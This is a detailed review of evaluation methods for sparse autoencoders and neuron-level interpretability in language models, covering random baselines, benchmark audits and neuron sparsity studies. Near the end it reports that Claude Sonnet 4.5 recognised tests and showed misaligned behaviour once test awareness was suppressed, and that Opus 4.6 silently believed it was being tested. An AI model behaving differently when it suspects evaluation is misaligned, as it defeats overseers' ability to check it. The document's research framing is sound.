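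The last two figures come from different baselines. These are the results for one SAE design in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 features active per token:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
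| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on both probing and causal editing. On interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder did almost as well as the trained SAE (0.88), but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 for causal editing, because it would score perfectly on isolation but have no effect on the target attribute. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than that. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the baselines came close to the trained SAEs, which themselves scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than changing nothing.

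Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests using three random seeds. The trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The two fully frozen designs did significantly worse than the trained SAEs in 39 of their 48 comparisons, but the soft-frozen decoder did so in only 2 of 12. The claim that random dictionaries match trained ones therefore rests mainly on the soft-frozen decoder, and with three seeds, a non-significant gap isn't good evidence that two designs are equal.

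That baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 along any direction that training pushes it towards, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen direction could reach a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But ten directions that each have a cosine of 0.6 to the feature, and are otherwise random, add up to a vector with a cosine of about 0.92 to it. RAVEL swaps many features at once, so a group like this could pass the test even though no single feature in it has the right direction.

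The tighter limit of 0.95 allows a component of at most 0.31, yet the causal-editing score was still 0.68. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence about any one feature.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random starts. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, though most of its decoder directions had moved little. But repeat training runs suggest that many features move much further by the end. If two runs had unrelated starts and stayed within the 0.8 limit, their directions for the same feature would typically have a cosine of at most about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionary, about half the features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7 in nearly all the other runs.

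The two published abstracts of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* draw different conclusions. The conference abstract says only that current metrics are not enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The November 2026 revision says that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The results support the conference abstract's narrower conclusion, and the revision's own discussion describes the work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

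### What the standard tests can detect

The interpretability and probing tests use only a feature's activations, so they don't measure what the feature writes. Chanin demonstrated this while auditing SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. He shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each feature kept its activations but wrote another feature's direction. He also built an SAE with entirely random weights, tuned to have the same number of active features.

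| Test | Trained | Decoder shuffled | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

A dictionary gets perfect scores on interpretability and probing even when nearly every feature writes the wrong direction. This explains much of the frozen decoder's success, since its encoder was still trained.

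The entirely random SAE scored lower than the trained one on every test, so training clearly helps. But the random SAE still scored 0.744 on probing, which could be mistaken for a modest success without a random baseline.

The last two tests in the table are based on SHIFT, the method that removed gender features from a classifier of professions. Spurious correlation removal measures how much of a classifier's bias, such as a gender bias, disappears when the experimenter removes the features most associated with that bias. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most to a classifier for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether the classifiers for other classes stay accurate.

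A test should also give high scores to good dictionaries. Chanin used synthetic data with 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on it, each with room for 4,096 features. He also built a perfect dictionary from the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most frequent features. On spurious correlation removal at its standard setting, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 features instead of 10, dictionaries that matched the true directions more closely tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with that match at the test's standard setting (−0.03). On the real model, scores on both tests fell during training when the tests removed 500 features.

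Chanin recommends avoiding both tests. Probing did much better. For concepts built from several features that the dictionary had room for, probing scores had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with how well the dictionary matched the true directions, depending on how many features the classifier used. He could not check interpretability or RAVEL this way, because they need real text and a real language model.

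### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In two versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. One of these also randomised the embeddings, while the other kept the trained ones. Another version was the model before training. As a negative control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared, so that no token had the same vector twice.

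They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures such as explained variance also did not reliably separate trained from randomised models. In smaller models, the randomised versions had noticeably lower label scores, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

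The entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In the randomised models it stayed low, and features tended to fire on one token or a few. Heap and colleagues treat entropy as a rough measure of how abstract a feature is. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract.

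A random model can have easily labelled features because its input already has structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W(Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ) = Σᵢ zᵢ (W dᵢ)

The directions are new, but their strengths are unchanged and therefore just as sparse. If one of the original directions represented the word "file", a dictionary trained on the output can still learn a feature for "file", and that feature's label will score well. The noise control removes this regularity.

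Random layers may also add structure of their own. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and Gaussian noise through a small random network. Before the network, the sparse data was much easier for SAEs to represent sparsely than the noise was. Afterward, SAEs could represent the two outputs almost equally sparsely. Heap and colleagues do not determine which explanation matters more in transformers.

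One contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, drawing on replies from other interpretability researchers, calls the results valid but attributes part of them to the labelling procedure. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained language model than in a random one. They compared labels and reconstruction but didn't test the effect of removing or amplifying a single feature.

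### Data with known features

On artificial data, researchers know the true features and can count how many a dictionary finds. When Korznikov and colleagues did this, three of four SAE architectures recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% when all features were equally likely to be active and 43% when the probabilities varied.

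A dictionary can explain this much variance without finding the features. Suppose, for example, that only one feature is active at a time and each dictionary direction has a cosine of 0.84 with the feature it represents. The dictionary then explains 0.84², or about 71%, of the squared length of every activation, but it has recovered none of the features if recovery requires a cosine of 0.9.

TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions also came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues therefore call that success an artefact of the simplified data, in which features occur independently. If they are right, the simplified data might also explain why the other three architectures failed.

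They repeated the experiment on the synthetic data Chanin used, which includes correlated features and hierarchies. The average best cosine between true and learned features was 0.31 to 0.50 for the same three architectures and 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. Chanin reports average cosines of 0.56 to 0.79 for trained SAEs of several architectures on this data. The averages aren't directly comparable, because Chanin's include only as many true features as the dictionary has entries. Even so, a figure like 9% applies to particular training settings and data, and isn't an estimate of the share of real features in a language model's dictionary.

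A dictionary entry can also match a feature's direction but have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit published in July 2026, used a toy model that had to fit 32 features into 8 dimensions. The model represented 22 of them and dropped the rest. For each of the 22, the audit found the dictionary entry with the closest decoder direction, ignoring its sign, and presented the feature on its own 500 times. If the entry never fired, the audit classified the match as causally inert, since removing an inactive entry changes nothing.

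| | Good dictionary | Poor dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First run, closest matches that never fired | 2 of 22 (9%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Second run, matches with a cosine of at least 0.9 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run, those matches that never fired | 2 of 22 (9%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

The abstract gives the 77% as a share of features that passed the 0.9 cut-off. The detailed results don't support this, because the 17 are only the closest matches, and just one is reported as above the cut-off. In the second run, the relevant figure for the poor dictionary is 17%, but it comes from only three features.

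All five inert matches in the second run have the same cause. The toy model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the dictionary had learned only one entry for each pair. Suppose an entry reads and writes along (1, 0). When the first feature is present at strength 1, the input is 1, so the entry fires. When the second is present at the same strength, the input is −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The entry's absolute cosine with both features is still 1.

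Pushing the entry's activation below zero still raised the second feature in the output and had little effect on the others. So the direction worked for steering even though the entry could never detect that feature. Taking the sign into account when matching would have excluded all five matches. In the first run of the poor dictionary, the main cause was instead that TopK set the matching entry to zero. The entry had a suitable direction, but other entries had larger activations.

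The audit then examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by example prompts. Only seven concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those matches never fired. One entry was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Errors in the estimated concept directions may explain this, so the result is weak evidence of how common inert matches are in real dictionaries.

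### Supervised dictionaries and probes

Researchers can also compare an SAE with a method that receives labels. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) builds supervised dictionaries for a task in which a model must choose between two names, and uses them as a reference for judging SAEs. Because the researchers decide in advance which variables the task requires, they know what a good dictionary should contain.

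Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, made a similar comparison on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Each known concept combined a word with its position, such as "actor" as the subject. For each concept, they measured how often the corresponding feature was more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. Guessing would score 50%. In three language models, the TopK SAEs scored 94% to 98%, and SAEs trained with the concept labels scored over 99%.

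The gap was larger in three sentence-embedding models, where the TopK SAEs scored 73% to 93% and the supervised SAEs scored 97% to nearly 100%. The TopK SAE with the lowest score explained 98% of the variance, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly but still lack a clean feature for a concept known to be in the text. The supervised SAEs had an advantage because they were trained to match the concepts in the test.

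*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of SAEs with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations with labelled examples. According to Chanin, classifiers built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations when examples were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. SAEs did better on some datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no way of combining them with other methods that consistently beat combining the other methods alone. Simple baselines were also about as good as SAEs at exposing spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets.

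In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results on a safety-related probing task and gave SAE research a lower priority, which is sensible for a team that needs a good detector.

Scoring below a probe is weak evidence that a feature lacks a computational role, though. A probe can use the whole activation to detect one labelled concept, while a feature the model uses need not match that concept. Suppose a model has one feature for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L", each with its own effect on later layers. A researcher tests for the letter L in either case, using a dataset of one quarter lowercase Ls, one quarter capital Ls and half other letters. The lowercase feature detects only half the Ls, so its accuracy is 75%, while a probe that combines both features can reach 100%.

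A probe's direction may also have no role itself, and in AxBench such directions steered even less well than SAE features.

Matching a random dictionary is more damaging than losing to a probe, because it means that passing the test is weak evidence that a feature is a real part of the model. Suppose 90% of features that are real parts pass, and so do 80% of features from a random dictionary. A pass then multiplies the odds that a feature is a real part by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Losing to a probe also barely changes those odds, because real parts and arbitrary directions would both usually lose.

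The random baselines mainly weaken evidence from label scores, single-feature probing and edits to large groups of features. They don't show that trained features lack roles. Korznikov and colleagues also did not test transcoders, which underlie the most detailed circuit results. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three frozen versions alongside it and compare the results test by test. Researchers could do the same for circuits, for example by repeating the swap of Texas for California with a transcoder whose decoder directions are frozen at random. If that also produced "Sacramento", the original result would be much weaker evidence for the trained features.

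## Are learned features the parts the model itself computes with?

A feature gives researchers a useful way to control a model if they can edit it and predict what the model will do. Some features have passed that test, at least in groups, such as the Texas and California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Predictable edits don't establish the stronger claim that the model's own computation consists of such features. In the toy dictionary, subtracting feature 3 lowers the logit by 2.2 whether or not any later layer works with that direction. For the model to compute with the features, later layers would have to read them as units, and the features would have to cover nearly everything those layers use.

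A dictionary's features can fail to match the parts the model computes with, even if the model uses each of the dictionary's directions. Suppose a model writes (1, 0) for a living thing and (0, 1) for a plural, so its activation for "dogs" is (1, 1). One later neuron reads the first coordinate and another reads the second. A third fires only when the two add up to more than 1.5, so it detects plural living things. If a dictionary had a direction for each of these three concepts and all three features fired at full strength, it would rebuild the activation as (2, 2). The L1 penalty favours the combined feature alone, as it did with base64 digits, so the features for "living" and "plural" would be inactive on "dogs" even though the model uses both concepts there.

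### What dictionaries leave out

Dictionaries also fail to reconstruct part of each activation, up to a third of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet. The size of this error does not measure how much of the computation is missing. If the activation is (10, 1) and the reconstruction is (10, 0), the dictionary explains 99% of the squared length, but a later neuron that reads only the second coordinate receives 0 instead of 1. The same error is harmless if no later layer reads that coordinate.

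A more direct test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how well the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model about as bad at predicting the next token as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying a circuit means inserting SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

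The same damage can look negligible when measured as a percentage of loss recovered instead of in compute. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a loss of 2.0, that no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.7, and that the excess over 1.7 is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.12 increases the excess from 0.30 to 0.42, about as much as a tenfold cut in compute would. But if setting the whole activation to zero gives a loss of 10, the same SAE "recovers" (10 − 2.12)/(10 − 2), or 98.5%, of the loss. The researchers Leo Gao and Neel Nanda both agreed with Bushnaq that such percentages are misleadingly large, but Nanda pointed out that the right scaling curve is hard to find, which makes any conversion into compute uncertain.

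The error is also partly systematic. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. New SAEs trained on the part of the error that the linear function could not predict performed poorly, and that part seemed to contain fewer unlearned features. A bigger dictionary would therefore probably not remove all of the error. Attribution graphs include the error as separate nodes, which keeps the output correct but leaves that part of the mechanism unexplained.

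### Circuits made of neurons

Describing an MLP layer by its neurons leaves no such error, because the layer's output is the sum of every neuron's activation times a fixed vector. Researchers moved away from neurons because they expected the description to be too large and too jumbled to read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is too large. Using sentences from Marks and colleagues, they built circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, first from neurons and then from LlamaScope SAE features. They chose each circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others.

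They judged the circuits by faithfulness and completeness. To measure completeness, they set the circuit's parts to their average values and checked how much of the model's performance remained. The ideal score is 0, because a higher score means that parts outside the circuit can also perform the task.

Two changes made the neurons look much better than in earlier comparisons. According to Arora and colleagues, previous work had counted the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. A single true neuron writes to thousands of those coordinates at once, so even a simple computation looks spread out. The first change, counting the true neurons instead, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, which computes the gradient with the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and part of each neuron's nonlinearity held constant.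 RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching the SAE features. When the researchers chose circuits without the paired sentences, neurons needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives.

The small size of feature circuits is therefore no longer a reason to prefer features to neurons. Both gave small, working circuits for the same behaviour, so a small working circuit cannot show which set of parts the model uses. A short list of neurons also doesn't guarantee a simple diagram, since it took about 100,000 connections among the thousand most important neurons to reach 80% faithfulness.

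Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same Llama model. Their method returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. The match is less striking because the researchers knew the earlier groups and picked the neurons by their descriptions. The steering results are better evidence. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, and of the six groups, only the one for the word "state" failed to change the top answer.

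They also changed the activation of a single neuron across 50 questions about capitals. The neuron was described as responding to the word "is" when referring to state capitals. In most of the questions, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". They had chosen this neuron because it had the highest estimated influence in its group. Even so, few single dictionary features have shown an effect this large unless their activations were pushed far beyond their normal range.

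### Do neurons have one job?

There was evidence for the other expectation, that individual neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An automated study at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

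In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread this evidence. He had started the OpenAI project, and in 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks no later neuron reads that combination. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the same image model were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the size and training data unchanged.

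In recent language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push in either direction along its output vector. Cammarata calls each direction a "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata himself says. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He describes this kind of growth as a neuron sprouting offshoots. This is plausible, but someone who expects offshoots will more easily see a relation between any two responses. A blind rating, like the one Bricken and colleagues used, would guard against this.

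A more systematic companion study comes from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on every forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

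Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest. On the made-up scaling curve above, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.0 would be equivalent to training with about a third of the compute, so the effect may not be so small. But Tigges and colleagues removed activations in every layer at once, whereas Bushnaq's estimate was for a single SAE at one layer.

The researchers next traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped the results into modes, each of which is one computational function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

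- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
- The descriptions allowed a model to write text on which neurons fired more strongly than anywhere in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

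The 95% figure is the weakest evidence of these, because random text is an easy test and, as with feature labels, false alarms could still outnumber correct detections for a neuron that rarely fires. The repair test is much better evidence, since the description has to supply what later layers need. The result applies to strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues found most of the neurons' influence, and it is less informative about weak ones.

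### Do the results hold in other models?

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models. In each, the question was how many neurons the model must keep on every token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share, which fell from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But they have so many more neurons that the number needed went up:

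| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These are dense models, in which every token passes through the whole MLP layer. A larger model may do more computation on each token, so the rise doesn't show that any neuron lacks a clear role. It does make a whole computation harder to read neuron by neuron.

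inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% leaves something out. The model that Goodfire tested has a shared expert that processes every token, and the study left it untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and brings the share needed down to 12%.

A further objection is that sorting the tokens may itself make neurons look selective. Neurons inside experts look selective only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in those models came from the sorting. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. inneratom-ai has not yet tested that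 model.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to the leading closed models. testingthewaters (2026) makes this point in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but expects at least some of the work to transfer. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with trillions of parameters.

### One concept at a time

A neuron can fire on unrelated texts but have the same effect in each. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron promotes "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

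Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. They read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, a relative of the logit lens that accounts for the later layers. The J-lens averages, over many token positions, how a small change in the activation would affect what comes later. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

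The 1% figure counts what a neuron adds on one occasion. A neuron could add different things on different occasions, for instance through its positive and negative poles, so the figure does not show that 99% of neurons have only one role. The figure also depends on the lens. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the J-lens average, and described an improved version that discards most of them. A lens that reads out tokens may also miss information that no token expresses.

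Facts, in contrast, seem to be stored in groups of neurons, even if single neurons are interpretable. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested using neurons to detect harmful text and steer models. Neurons were generally better at detection than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. As with features, good steering shows that a direction has a useful effect, but not that it is the only sensible unit.

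### What neurons cannot replace

Neurons exist only inside MLP layers. The architecture doesn't single out any coordinates in the residual stream, so anyone who wants to divide it into parts has to learn or choose the directions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream has much more need for compression. If that is right, dictionaries and neurons compete less than they seem to, since a dictionary could describe what passes between layers and neurons could describe what an MLP layer does with it.

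This would also explain how a neuron could respond to several features without superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this could happen if a network had enough neurons to give each feature its own, but represented the features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons.

In that case a rotated set of axes would describe the layer better than its neurons do, and an older image model provides some evidence of this. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and finds that the principal components give more complete and more interpretable explanations. AlexNet is very different from a current language model, and Cammarata would presumably attribute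 the result to its architecture, but the neuron studies still need to show that neurons do better than rotated axes.

Dictionaries have also revealed things that nobody was looking for, such as the refusal feature that Anthropic traced in multiple-choice questions. A neuron might have worked as well, but Anthropic found the feature with a dictionary.

### What makes an interpretation genuine?

Some researchers think a model has real parts and that an interpretation is genuine if it identifies them. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. That aim makes most sense if such components exist. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues now hold this view, with neurons as the parts.

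Tigges and colleagues list three findings that would have proved them wrong: single neurons rarely have identifiable roles, and the meaningful units are clusters or directions instead; the inputs that activate neurons most strongly are too varied for any short description; or the descriptions are too vague to predict when neurons fire. For dictionary features, the equivalent findings would be that the features change from one training run to the next, that a random dictionary reproduces their effects, or that the dictionary's errors carry computation no dictionary can capture. For many dictionary features, though not all, repeat training runs already count against the view that the model computes with them.

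On a second view, a dictionary is a convenient description, much as a map can use any of several grids. Paulo and Belrose hold a similar view. Two dictionaries can then differ and both be useful, so a feature's failure to reappear in another dictionary is not evidence against this view. A dictionary is still a poor description if its predictions fail on new text or if a simpler description predicts as well. The view would understate the role of features if experiments showed that later layers respond to one dictionary's features as units and not to other ways of dividing the same activation.

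A third group judges methods by what they help people do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how well sparse codes rebuilt activations, and concluded that they could not tell how much a lower but non-zero error mattered. They learned more from experiments on practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

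Nanda and colleagues' main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple steering. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs a powerful way to discover unexpected things in a model, such as a hidden goal, but they think a researcher who already knows what to look for should build a dataset for it.

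By this standard, a method fails if prompting, probing or steering does the job equally well. It is harder to say what would refute the standard itself. Nanda and colleagues accept that ambitious reverse-engineering might work with more time, and say they would welcome any complex method that verifiably worked. The clearest sign that they had judged too early would be such a success from research that had shown nothing on practical tasks for years. One commenter on their statement already objects that nobody could have named the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work beforehand.

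Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months and towards descriptions of model cognition at other levels of abstraction. He puts reasons of urgency first. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and investigators need to explain actual cases of misbehaviour. Neither reason suggests that features or neurons are the wrong parts, so the shift shouldn't count as evidence against them.

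Some newer tools do not divide activations into parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model seemed to believe, without saying so, that it was being tested. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that nobody can trace a description to the part of the activation that produced it, and that the reported thoughts may be made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their cases with independent methods. This is a sensible answer for each case, but it means that the descriptions depend on other tools for their credibility.
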